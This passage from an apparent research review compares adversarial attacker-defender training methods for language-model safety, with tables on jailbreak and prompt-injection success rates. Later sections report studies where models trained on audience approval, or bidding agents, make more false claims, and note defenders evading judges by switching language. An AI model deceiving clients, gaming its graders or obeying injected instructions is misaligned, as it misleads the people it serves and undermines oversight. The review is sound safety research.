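|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 100.0% | 82.4% | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 98.4% | 82.8% | 52.2 |
| AdvGame-DPO-MD | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% | 61.3 |
| AdvGame-IPO-MD | 4.7% | 7.8% | 13.0% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 64.4 |
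| AdvGame-GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 93.6% | 85.2% | 51.5 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 98.8% | 84.4% | 33.6 |
| Self-RedTeam, retrained | 14.9% | 11.5% | 32.3% | 72.8% | 75.6% | 13.6 |
| AdvGame-DPO-MD | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 69.9% | 88.0% | 41.0 |
| AdvGame-IPO-MD | 9.6% | 6.3% | 43.3% | 78.8% | 89.6% | 39.2 |
| AdvGame-GRPO | 1.7% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 45.6% | 80.8% | 20.7 |

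On Qwen, the DPO and IPO versions reduced attack success by much more than Self-RedTeam did and still answered most harmless requests. The claim that the defender also becomes more helpful is less well supported. Arena-Hard scores rose, but the DPO version's AlpacaEval score fell from 29.9 to 27.6, and its score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 68.1 to 64.5.

The Llama results are weaker. The DPO version answers only 69.9% of harmless prompts that look like attacks, down from 98.8%, and DAN prompts still succeed 42% of the time. Attacks almost never succeed against the GRPO version, but it refuses more than half of the harmless prompts that look like attacks.

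Paulus and colleagues attribute the drop in compliance to the Llama attacker, which they think is too weak to write many harmless prompts that look like attacks. The toy game shows how this could happen. Suppose harmful and harmless seeds are equally common, and the attacker disguises 90% of the harmful ones but only 30% of the harmless ones. Three quarters of the suspicious-looking prompts are then harmful, and the best defender complies with 0.7% of them. If the attacker disguised both kinds equally often, the best defender would comply with half.

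Methods that don't train against a learning attacker can match some of these safety scores, and on Llama, AdvGame's advantage over them is mostly in usefulness. Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with circuit breakers and with latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal representations. Both baselines started from the slightly older Llama 3 8B. On HarmBench, attack success was 7.3% against circuit breakers and 7.0% against latent adversarial training, about the same as the 7.4% against AdvGame. On DAN, it was at most 1% against either baseline and 42% against AdvGame. AdvGame had much better general scores, with 41.0 on Arena-Hard compared with 22.1 for circuit breakers and 20.7 for latent adversarial training. It also answered 69.9% of the harmless prompts that look like attacks, while circuit breakers answered 48.4% and latent adversarial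 training 68.0%.

### The same baseline in different laboratories

Three teams have measured the Self-RedTeam defender built on Qwen2.5-7B. Paulus and colleagues used the published weights, as Wen and colleagues did for MAGIC. Attack success rates after training were:

| Test | Liu and colleagues | Wen and colleagues | Paulus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 16.1% | 23.7% | 16.8% |
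| WildJailbreak | 48.9% | 44.2% | 41.1% |
| DAN | 22.2% | 32.3% | 36.3% |

The teams used different judges, so differences of several points are unsurprising. All three agree that Self-RedTeam helps on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. On DAN, Paulus and colleagues found no improvement over the original model. This matches Wen and colleagues' result but not the large fall that Liu and colleagues reported.

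The Llama results do not agree in this way, because Paulus and colleagues trained their own Self-RedTeam model from the public code. Its HarmBench rate of 14.9% is close to the 14.4% that Liu and colleagues reported, but its WildJailbreak rate was 11.5% instead of 21.4%, and its DAN rate was 32.3% instead of 23.9%. It answered only 72.8% of harmless prompts that look like attacks, compared with 93.6% for the published version. The retrained model is a more cautious defender, and its low AlpacaEval score (13.1, against 29.9 for the original Llama) resembles what Liu and colleagues saw on Qwen when they left out the supervised data.

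Paulus and colleagues blame AdvGame's drop in compliance on the weak attacker, not their method, because Self-RedTeam shows a similar drop on Llama. Self-RedTeam's published compliance figure of 93.6% contradicts that premise. A Llama model can play both roles and keep most of its compliance, at least when training includes supervised examples. Compared with Self-RedTeam's published results, AdvGame's defender resists far more WildJailbreak attacks but also refuses far more harmless requests.

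### Results under adaptive attacks

Paulus and colleagues then attacked the trained models directly, using requests from HarmBench's test set. The last column gives results for AdvGame's own attacker, which writes ten prompts per request without seeing any answers.

| Defender | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, original | 61.6% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 55.6% |
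| Self-RedTeam | 23.4% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| AdvGame-DPO-MD | 25.3% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 11.3% |
| AdvGame-IPO-MD | 30.0% | 8.4% | 9.1% | 8.8% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, original | 42.8% | 42.5% | 49.0% | 34.4% |
| Self-RedTeam, retrained | 25.3% | 23.7% | 34.5% | 15.9% |
| AdvGame-DPO-MD | 24.4% | 9.1% | 12.8% | 9.7% |
| AdvGame-IPO-MD | 35.3% | 10.3% | 9.4% | 9.8% |

The results for PAIR and TAP are the best evidence that AdvGame's robustness extends beyond the attacker it was trained against. Neither attack was used in training, both adapt to the model under test, and their success rates fell by roughly three quarters or more on both base models.

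There is no such advantage against GCG, an attack that needs access to the model's internals. On Qwen, GCG succeeded slightly more often against AdvGame-DPO-MD (25.3%) than against Self-RedTeam (23.4%). The Qwen percentages all fit a test of 320 requests; if that was the size, the gap is six requests and could be chance. GCG also succeeded more often against the IPO version than against Self-RedTeam on both base models. The defender gets little practice with unreadable prompts like GCG's, because training penalizes the attacker for writing them.

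PAIR succeeded against MAGIC's defender on the same Qwen model in 25.3% of cases, and GCG in 11.3%. The two teams measured almost the same PAIR rate for the original model (44.4% and 45.0%), so AdvGame's lower figure probably reflects a real difference. The GCG figures are harder to compare because Wen and colleagues ran a short attack that succeeded against the original model in only 43.9% of cases.

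AdvGame's attacker ranked second, behind GCG, against the original Qwen model, which is impressive for a method that has no access to the target's replies. Against the original Llama model, it ranked last of the four attacks. The table doesn't show how much the attacker learned from the game, because it includes no untrained attacker given the same ten attempts.

Paulus and colleagues ran the attacks at their default settings. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues were stronger, which suggests that success rates measured at default settings are lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve.

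### Whether scalar rewards can work

AdvGame-GRPO had large swings in reward during training and did worse than the paired versions on Qwen. The moving average, which helped DPO a lot, made GRPO's safety scores worse. DPO can learn from pairs that another model wrote. GRPO is designed for samples from the current policy, but an averaged generator samples from a slightly different policy. Paulus and colleagues say that better tuning and reward design might help GRPO.

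*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, presents AdvGRPO, which trains a separate attacker and defender with GRPO. GPT-4.1 scores several qualities on a scale from 0 to 1. For the attacker, these include how harmful the answer it obtains is and how faithful the prompt is to its objective. The attacker trains alone first so that the defender doesn't dominate from the start. The attacker can also hold a conversation of several turns, with a reward for each turn.

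The main technical change is to normalise each score before combining them. Suppose that, within a group of attempts, one score has a standard deviation of 0.4 and another 0.04. If the algorithm adds the raw scores, the first contributes 100 times as much variance as the second, which then has almost no effect on the update. Dividing each score by its own standard deviation gives both the same influence, and designers can then choose the weights.

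Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the resulting defenders reach competitive safety and keep their general ability. GRPO therefore probably failed in AdvGame because of the set-up, and paired comparisons are not the only way to train two separate models. However, the rewards needed several fixes. An answer to an English request scores zero if more than 30% of its letters are non-Latin, because a defender could otherwise evade the judge by switching language. An attacker's prompt scores zero if its formatting suggests that the attacker has started answering the harmful request itself.

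The attacker's prompts still became less varied during training, and two recent techniques for preventing this did not solve the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the loss of variety may limit the defender's robustness to unfamiliar attacks.

### Repetitive attackers and forgetful defenders

A moving average with a memory of about 20 steps can smooth training, but it can't preserve a skill that the defender last needed hundreds of steps ago. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) define this forgetting as a rise in the success rate of attacks that worked at an earlier step when they are replayed against the current defender. They argue that forgetting reinforces the attacker's tendency to repeat itself. An attacker with few strategies trains a narrow defender, and the defender's lapses draw the attacker back to those strategies.

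DACE builds on MAGIC, with separate models and GRPO, and addresses both problems through a shared archive of successful attacks. The archive sorts attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of risk and 10 styles of attack. The attacker earns a bonus for filling sparse cells:

bonus = (entropy gained by adding this attack) / (most entropy any single attack could add)

The bonus is zero if the attack makes the archive less even. The denominator keeps the bonus from shrinking towards zero as the archive grows, because one attack among thousands hardly changes the entropy. The attacker labels its own strategy, so it could earn the bonus by mislabelling a familiar attack. Yu and colleagues use supervised examples and a format reward to limit this, and check the labels afterwards.

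DACE mixes archived attacks into each of the defender's batches. Each archived attack has a count of successes S and failures F, and its estimated threat is (1 + S)/(2 + S + F). The counts shrink at the start of every round, by 10% by default, so old evidence gradually loses weight. To choose which attacks to replay, the algorithm draws a random value for each one from a distribution based on its counts and takes the highest draws. An attack with few trials is therefore sometimes replayed even when its estimate is not among the highest.

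Two refusals in a row can remove a dangerous attack from the archive, although Yu and colleagues write that a single lucky refusal can't. A new attack enters with one success and an estimated success rate of 0.67. If the defender refuses it in the next round, the estimate falls to 0.49, still above the removal threshold of 0.45. After a second consecutive refusal, the estimate is 0.38 and the total count of 2.7 exceeds the minimum of 2, so the algorithm removes the attack. An attack that still works half the time would be refused twice in a row in a quarter of cases.

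They report better robustness to unfamiliar attacks with no loss of general ability. The design changes both the attacker's reward and the defender's data, so a gain over MAGIC would not by itself show which change caused it.

### Two games with other players

DuoGuard, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the answering model with a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Iterative DPO trains a generator to write examples that the classifier gets wrong, and the classifier then learns from them. This game avoids much of AdvGame's difficulty, because a classifier doesn't have to stay good at conversation. The classifier can still raise false alarms, which are its counterpart to over-refusal, and it protects a chatbot only if the developer runs the two together.

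*The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains the two models to cooperate, using a method called WaltzRL. A conversation agent answers the user, a feedback agent comments on safety, and the conversation agent adopts the useful suggestions while still addressing only the original request. Training uses 10,000 attack prompts from WildJailbreak and 10,000 harmless borderline requests from OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, split evenly between two stages. The feedback agent can help with both unsafe answers and needless refusals, but because the prompts come from existing datasets, neither agent learns to search for new weaknesses.

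## Training against a population of opponents

DACE stores old attacks as text and replays them. Developers can also save frozen copies of the old attackers' weights and keep training the defender against them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, explain why training against only the latest attacker may not be enough. Suppose an attacker switches from one kind of attack to another. The defender learns to handle the new kind, but it no longer practises the old defence, and later updates can overwrite it. The attacker then returns to the old kind, and the defender has to relearn its defence. If every batch mixes old and new attackers, the defender's reward falls as soon as it forgets an old defence.

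### Fictitious play and policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, is the oldest method of this kind. In each round, a player finds a best response to the average of its opponent's past play. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player might start with rock and treat its own history as the opponent. It then chooses paper until paper makes up more than two thirds of the history, when scissors becomes the best response. Runs of the same choice grow longer, but the share of each choice approaches a third. In any finite two-player zero-sum game, the averages converge to an equilibrium, although the current choice may keep cycling, as with multiplicative weights.

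Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, choose the mixture of old opponents more carefully. An oracle here is a training procedure that returns a best response. One round has four steps:

1. Play all the stored policies against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
2. Solve the table as a small game, for example for its Nash equilibrium. The solution gives each stored policy a probability.
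3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new policy to the store and repeat.

The rule in step 2 is a free choice. Weighting all stored policies equally gives fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the newest policy gives ordinary training against the latest opponent.

Suppose a developer has stored three policies with these win rates for the row player:

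| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Policy 2 | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Policy 3 | 40% | 70% | 50% |

Each policy beats its predecessor, but policy 3 loses to policy 1, so training against policy 3 alone might rediscover something like policy 1. The shortcut for three-way cycles gives policies 1, 2 and 3 equilibrium weights in the ratio 2:1:3, or 33%, 17% and 50%.

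Suppose that training against this mixture produces policy 4, which wins 70% of the time against policies 1 and 3 but 40% against policy 2. Its win rate against the mixture is 65%, so the mixture's exploitability is at least 15 percentage points. Solving the enlarged table gives policies 1 to 4 weights of 0%, 40%, 20% and 40%. Policy 1 drops out, and the next training run is against a mixture of the other three.

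The process stops when no new policy can win more than half the time against the mixture, which is then an equilibrium of the full game. With exact best responses and finitely many strategies, it must eventually stop, because every round before the last adds a strategy that was not yet in the table. Neither condition holds in practice for language models, so failing to find a better policy may only mean that the search was weak. The guarantee also applies only to the mixture, so a developer who deploys policy 4 alone has a model that loses 60% of the time to policy 2.

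### An early red-teaming population

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to language-model safety. Its gamified red-teaming solver keeps a population of attackers, which stand in for human testers with different backgrounds, and has them hold multi-turn conversations with the defenders. The solver applies Nash solvers and fictitious play to a table of results to combine the stored policies, and it measures how varied the attacks are.

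They were reacting to attackers trained against a fixed defender. In one earlier experiment they cite, 78% of such an attacker's prompts fell into two themes. They report that the results of matches between their policies fit the "spinning top" hypothesis, which holds that cycles are most common among players of middling skill. If that is right, a population matters most in the middle of training. They claim that their method converges to an approximate equilibrium, but such a result depends on how good the best responses are.

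### Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization

In multiplayer Nash preference optimisation (MNPO), several policies answer the same prompt. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, a different team from the one behind SPPO, presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. With n players, player i maximises

average of P(y_i beats the other n − 1 answers) − τ · KL(π_i ‖ π_ref)

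They model this probability with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two answers: exp(R(y_i)) divided by the sum of exp(R(y_j)) over all n answers. Three equally good answers each win a third of the time. Plackett–Luce still gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent cycles. The update rule can, because it averages pairwise win rates instead:

π_i,next(y) = [product over j ≠ i of π_j(y)]^(1/(n−1)) · exp(η · average over j ≠ i of P(y beats π_j)) / Z

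In the main version, the opponents are the model's own recent checkpoints. Training minimises the distance between a target and

log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − [sum over j of λ_j · log(π_(t−j)(y_w)/π_(t−j)(y_l))]

where π_(t−j) is the checkpoint from j rounds ago and λ_j is its weight. The current policy writes both answers, and the judge compares only those two. Old checkpoints enter only through the probabilities they assign, so they work as extra reference policies, and the model never has to beat an answer that an old checkpoint wrote. By this way of counting, DPO already has two players and INPO three.

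#### Results with more players

Wu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds, with a reward model as the judge. GPT-5-mini scored the tests.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |

MNPO's lead over INPO is small on AlpacaEval and larger on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval lead was 1.4 points with a second judge and 4.8 with a third. But Wu and colleagues searched a grid of values for MNPO's history weights and ran INPO with the settings from its paper, so tuning may explain part of the difference. They also cite MNPO's score on a 30-problem mathematics competition as a sign of superior reasoning, but MNPO solved only one problem (3.33%), while the baselines solved none.

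The AlpacaEval score was 53.3% with one player, 54.3% with two, 57.3% with three and 57.4% with four, so adding the fourth player raised it by only 0.1 percentage points.

Another version gives each player its own reward model. With three players, the best policy scored 59.6% on AlpacaEval, but its Arena-Hard score of 51.2% was lower than the main version's. Three-player training beat two-player training by 1.8 to 3.9 points on AlpacaEval, but it also used one more reward model, which may explain the gain.

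#### Which equilibrium claims hold

Guarantees for two-player zero-sum games don't automatically hold in games with more players. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them one point. If all three choose at random, they are in equilibrium and each averages zero. If two of them switch to always choosing heads while the third keeps choosing at random, the third loses an average of one point per round. Its equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee its equilibrium payoff, even though the game is zero-sum.

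With three or more players, requiring the payoffs to add up to a constant doesn't make equilibria easier to find either. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. Three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard to solve as general two-player games.

Wu and colleagues write out two proofs. The first shows that the loss in each round has a unique minimiser, and the second shows that a simpler loss with a constant target has the same minimiser when both answers come from the current policy. As printed, the update multiplies win rates by η while the simpler loss divides by η, so the two agree only at η = 1, which looks like a slip in notation. Neither proof concerns convergence to an equilibrium.

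The paper relies on earlier theory for convergence. It claims that if all players share a judge, the average policy approaches an equilibrium with an error of about 1/√T, because the game is constant-sum. That reason is insufficient for three or more players, but part of the claim still holds because of the pairwise averaging in the update. If the players also start from the same policy, they remain identical. The product in the update is then the current policy, and the rule becomes the two-player multiplicative-weights update. Its average policy approaches an equilibrium of the two-player game without a penalty, but the extra players do not strengthen the guarantee, and the current policy can still cycle.

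Even this argument doesn't cover the version used in the experiments, where the opponents are earlier checkpoints that differ from the current policy and training returns the last policy after three rounds. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no formal guarantee when the judges differ.

### Agents that use tools

The clearest tests of stored opponents involve agents that browse the web or call other software. The main weakness of these agents is indirect prompt injection, in which a web page or other tool output contains instructions meant to divert the agent from its user's task. Both studies below compare training with and without a population of opponents.

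#### Storing past attackers

In ARLAS, Wang and colleagues' method, an agent completes web tasks while an attacker tries to make it leak a user's private information. Both models start by imitating successful episodes from larger models, then train with GRPO. The algorithm draws an attacker uniformly from all past checkpoints for each of the agent's training episodes. The attacker trains only against the latest agent, so it can't earn reward with attacks that work only on outdated versions. The game isn't strictly zero-sum, although Wang and colleagues call it that, because both players lose a point if the agent fails its task without leaking anything.

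In tests against four attackers, the average attack success rate on Gemma 3 12B agents was 15% without population training and 12% with it. The agents completed about 48% of tasks in both cases. Around half of the gain came from ARLAS's own attacker, whose success rate fell from about 40% to 34%. The agent had trained against earlier versions of that attacker, so this part of the gain is weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar opponents.

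The difference between the attackers was much larger. Against the original model, the final attacker succeeded 55% of the time if the agent had trained with a population, but only 11% of the time if it had not. This is plausibly because an attacker facing a forgetful agent can keep winning by reusing old attacks, without finding better ones.

Later agents also did at least as well as earlier ones against the earlier attackers. For example, the attacker from iteration 5 succeeded 24% of the time against the agent from the same iteration and 19% of the time against the agent from iteration 15. This is consistent with training without forgetting, but the comparison covers only the version with a population.

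#### Storing both sides

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains the attacker, as well as the defender, against stored opponents. Both players start from Qwen3.5-9B, and the attacker can revise its approach several times within one task. The defender earns 1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for failing it safely and −1 if the attack succeeds. Of the episodes with an attack, 40% pair the current attacker with the current defender, 25% pair the current attacker with a stored defender, 25% pair the current defender with a stored attacker, and 10% use fixed attacks.

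CoER gives each role four slots for old checkpoints. It ranks checkpoints by their recent average reward and fills most slots with high scorers. This takes less compute than solving a table of results, as PSRO does, but has no equilibrium guarantee. An old attacker that the defender has learned to handle will score badly and may lose its slot, and the defender could then forget how to handle it.

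Zhang and colleagues removed the stored opponents from one or both roles. Every run that still used stored opponents had them in the same total share of episodes. Columns two and three show results for the defender under adaptive attack.

| Stored opponents | Attack success | Tasks completed safely | Attacker's success against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 51.7% | 57.4% |
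| Attackers only | 28.0% | 52.1% | 58.2% |
| Defenders only | 27.5% | 52.7% | 63.1% |
| Both | 26.4% | 54.1% | 65.7% |

Storing attackers alone, as ARLAS does, made almost no difference to the defender here. Storing both attackers and defenders prevented 25 more successful attacks out of 1,187, but each version was trained only once. The attacker used to test all the defenders came from the run with both populations, which gave that run's defender an advantage. As in ARLAS, the attacker improved more than the defender.

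The main result, a much lower attack success rate of 0.2%, came after another stage of training. In this stage, stored attackers challenged two stronger models, and the defender learned from demonstrations in which those models completed the task safely. When the co-trained defender learned from these demonstrations, attack success fell to 0.25%, compared with 9.0% when it learned from demonstrations made under fixed attacks. Stored attackers therefore seem more useful for producing training data than as opponents during training, although the comparison doesn't show whether a single trained attacker would have done as well.

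Results against other attackers were less impressive. When GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks on a separate benchmark, they succeeded against the original model 37.4% of the time, against the co-trained defender 15.8% and against the final defender 14.1%. The last stage of training hardly changed resistance to this unfamiliar attacker, though it raised safe completion from 70.4% to 77.1%.

Zhang and colleagues also searched directly for a best response by freezing the final defender and continuing to train an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started at 0.36% and peaked at 0.59%. With so few early successes to learn from, the attacker might have become stronger from a different starting point.

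#### Other recent designs

According to *CoER*, *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker against several defenders in varied environments, then uses the resulting attacks to train later models, including GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's developers attribute better robustness to more search by the attacker, more self-play computation and more training environments. They don't list the number of opponents as a separate factor. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) trains an attacker and a defender together on tasks with several tool calls. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward, which combines safety and usefulness.

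### What stored opponents cost

CoER's eight slots each hold a model with 9 billion parameters, for a total of about 144 gigabytes of weights. Running the stored models takes more computing resources than storing them, with 16 of the 40 GPUs that generate training episodes used to serve stored opponents. Each new checkpoint also needs at least 224 scored episodes before it can compete for a permanent slot.

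A full PSRO table would take more computation than MNPO, because MNPO's old checkpoints only score existing answers. Ten policies in a preference game form 45 pairs, and estimating each pair's win rate to within about three percentage points takes roughly 1,000 comparisons, or 45,000 in total.

Near-duplicates waste some of this effort. If the store in the PSRO example held three copies of policy 3, uniform sampling would choose that policy 60% of the time instead of 33%. Solving the table would still give the copies a combined weight of 50%, so they wouldn't distort the mixture, but they would take up storage and evaluation time. Uniform sampling also means that the agent trains against the newest opponent less often as the store grows. With 15 stored attackers, ARLAS's agent meets each one in only about 7% of episodes.

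A moving average needs just one extra copy of the weights per player, however long training lasts. In the ablation by Paulus and colleagues, removing the moving average eliminated more than half of the safety improvement. That effect is far larger than the two or three points that populations gained on tool-using agents, although the tasks differ too much to rank the methods directly. A moving average also blends old policies into one set of weights, so a developer can't recover an earlier attacker and test whether the defender still withstands it.

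## Agents rewarded for beating rivals in markets, elections, debates and games

An attacker trained for safety testing exposes weaknesses that developers can repair, but a model trained to outsell a rival sends its output straight to the public. In El and Zou's experiments, the audience's preference alone determines which messages a model learns from, so a message's truth matters only if it affects that preference.

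### Training on the audience's choice

El and Zou fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon electronics listings, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing, and El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini simulated the 20 audience members, who wrote down their thoughts before choosing.

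The experiments compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model only on the winning message:

loss = −log π(m_w|a)

where a is the source item and m_w is the winning message with its reasoning. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what the audience thought:

loss = −log π(m_w|a) − [sum over the 20 members of log π(thoughts|a, both messages)]

A vote gives one verdict on a whole message, whereas written thoughts can show which parts worked.

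GPT-4o checked each message using a yes-or-no question for each kind of harm. A message counted as "disinformation" if it introduced numbers or quantitative claims that the source lacked. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the post gave 80. This differs from the usual meaning of the word, because the test misses false statements without numbers and flags correct figures taken from elsewhere. The other questions covered deceptive selling, charged populist language and encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts.

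In the table, "wins" is the share of audience choices won against the untrained model, and the other columns give the share of messages flagged.

| Model | Sales: wins | Deceptive selling | Elections: wins | Disinformation | Populism | Social media: wins | Disinformation | Unsafe acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 50% | 0.91% | 50% | 5.70% | 26.69% | 50% | 1.66% | 1.60% |
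| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 1.43% | 52.4% | 6.97% | 30.01% | 55.4% | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 1.27% | 53.0% | 7.23% | 29.87% | 57.5% | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, untrained | 50% | 2.28% | 50% | 5.08% | 23.02% | 50% | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.41% | 54.2% | 6.41% | 24.45% | 52.8% | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.60% | 54.9% | 6.41% | 24.97% | 52.4% | 5.53% | 1.37% |

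### The headline figures

The paper's abstract reports a 6.3% rise in sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation. These gains and harms are measured on different scales. The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3% rise in sales means simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The harms are relative increases from low base rates. Deceptive marketing rose from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more per thousand. Disinformation rose from 5.70% to 6.97% in the election task and from 1.66% to 4.79% in the social media task.

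Only the two engagement figures come from the same trained model. The sales figures combine Llama's win rate after rejection fine-tuning with its deception rate after text feedback, and the election figures combine Llama's vote share with Qwen's disinformation. The trained model that gained 6.3 points in sales produced 5.7% more deceptive marketing, and the one that gained 4.9 points in vote share produced 26.2% more disinformation.

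The engagement result is also the only one of the three that clearly exceeds sampling error. With about 1,000 messages per model, its 3.1-point rise is about four standard errors, while the rise in election disinformation is only slightly more than one. The sales result is even weaker. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, flagging 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of the untrained Llama's and 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% of those written after text feedback. Most of the difference comes from the single 1.76% figure for the untrained model.

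El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of a short biography. Training again raised win rates, but it raised harms less consistently. Deceptive selling and populism again rose in all four trained versions. Unsafe encouragement and social media disinformation each fell in three of four, and election disinformation was unchanged on average. Across all 20 combinations of model, method and harm, the harm rose in 18 with the original audience and 13 with the new one.

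The persuasive gain also carried over to people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products and chose the text-feedback Llama's version 56.2% of the time, almost exactly the simulated rate. They were choosing the description that would make them more likely to buy, so the result doesn't show whether they noticed false claims.

### How much depends on having a rival

Let P(y beats π) be the chance that the audience prefers message y to another message from the model, with ties split evenly. The model writes both messages, so either could be y, and a model that fitted the winners exactly would become

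π_next(y) = 2 · π(y) · P(y beats π)

This objective has no equilibrium term and no KL penalty. Training lasts one round and includes no opponent that adapts. When P is near one half, the update is close to multiplicative weights with η = 2, so more rounds would not bring the policy to an equilibrium when preferences are cyclic.

The update shows how a small persuasive advantage can spread. Suppose 5% of pitches contain a false claim, and those pitches beat honest ones 60% of the time. Their share rises to about 6% after one round, a relative increase of 19%, and to 25% after ten rounds.

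The same result could occur without a contest. If each audience member had a fixed score for every message, the developer could collect ratings one message at a time, compare them afterwards and get the same training data. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a model learns from an audience's approval, and competition is one reason a company might train a model that way. A control with separate ratings would show whether seeing two messages side by side affects the result.

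Training on randomly chosen messages would be an equally useful control, because fine-tuning can change a model in ways unrelated to what the audience likes. Qwen's share of deceptive pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43% after rejection fine-tuning, although its sales hardly improved. Its rate of social media disinformation nearly tripled after text feedback, but under the formula, no kind of message can more than double in one round. Sampling error or a side effect of fine-tuning could explain the excess.

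The name "Moloch's Bargain" refers to an essay about competition in which everyone sacrifices something of value to keep up. One comparison in the paper fits that description. When the two trained versions of a model competed, the text-feedback version won between 49.5% and 53.6% of choices, so most of the advantage over an untrained model disappeared, while the changes in what they wrote remained. But neither version trained against an improved rival, so the experiment can't show that the harms would keep growing. Training also didn't always increase harm, since Llama's social media posts won more often afterwards and contained less disinformation.

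### Bidders that rewrite their instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents bid for a contract, each with a private profile of its real abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o plays both the client, who sees only what the bidders say, and an auditor, who sees the profiles and counts false claims. After a session, the agent reviews the transcript and rewrites its own instructions once, but its weights do not change. The study covered 50 scenarios and six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The averages below weight the six models equally.

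| Instructions | Win rate | Sessions with a false claim | False claims per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception not mentioned | 6% | 88% | 3.3 |
| Deception permitted | 7% | 94% | 3.6 |
| Deception not mentioned, after rewriting | 37% | 94% | 3.7 |
| Deception permitted, after rewriting | 41% | 95% | 3.8 |

The agents already made false claims in 88% of sessions before any rewriting, although Ying and colleagues describe deception as emerging spontaneously through this process. The results also don't establish that the extra deception won the contracts, because permitting the agents to deceive raised the number of false claims almost as much as rewriting their instructions did but barely changed the win rate. The rewritten instructions must have helped in another way, perhaps by making the false claims more convincing or by addressing the client's needs better.

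Some agents received guidance to favour honest strategies when they rewrote their instructions. Gemini then won every contest, which does not fit well with the paper's subtitle, "When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins". However, by the paper's own count of deceptive claims, the guidance did not make Gemini or Kimi K2 honest. They made 5.3 to 5.4 such claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after unguided rewriting. The paper interprets the higher figure as rhetorical effort, despite its own definition of the measure.

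Deceptive strategies transferred better than honest ones to new contracts in one small test. Across nine unseen scenarios, Qwen won every contest when its instructions had been developed under deceptive guidance and 67% when they had been developed under honest guidance. All the scenarios involved a rival bidder, so the study doesn't show whether an agent seeking a client's approval without a rival would develop the same strategies.

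### Debates under threat of removal

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, also kept the model weights fixed and changed only the prompts and feedback that agents read during a debate. Four models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic proposed answers over several rounds and saw all earlier proposals each time. In the competitive version, the prompt described a zero-sum game with one winner and warned that the loser would be "removed from the platform".

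A language model rated each answer for flattery, inflammatory tone, exaggerated claims about the agent's own work and attacks on others. These ratings make up the over-competition score, where lower is better. Accuracy is the share of responses containing the correct answer. Factuality is the average rating of an answer's claims, which are checked against web search results and rated from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

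| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult search questions | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
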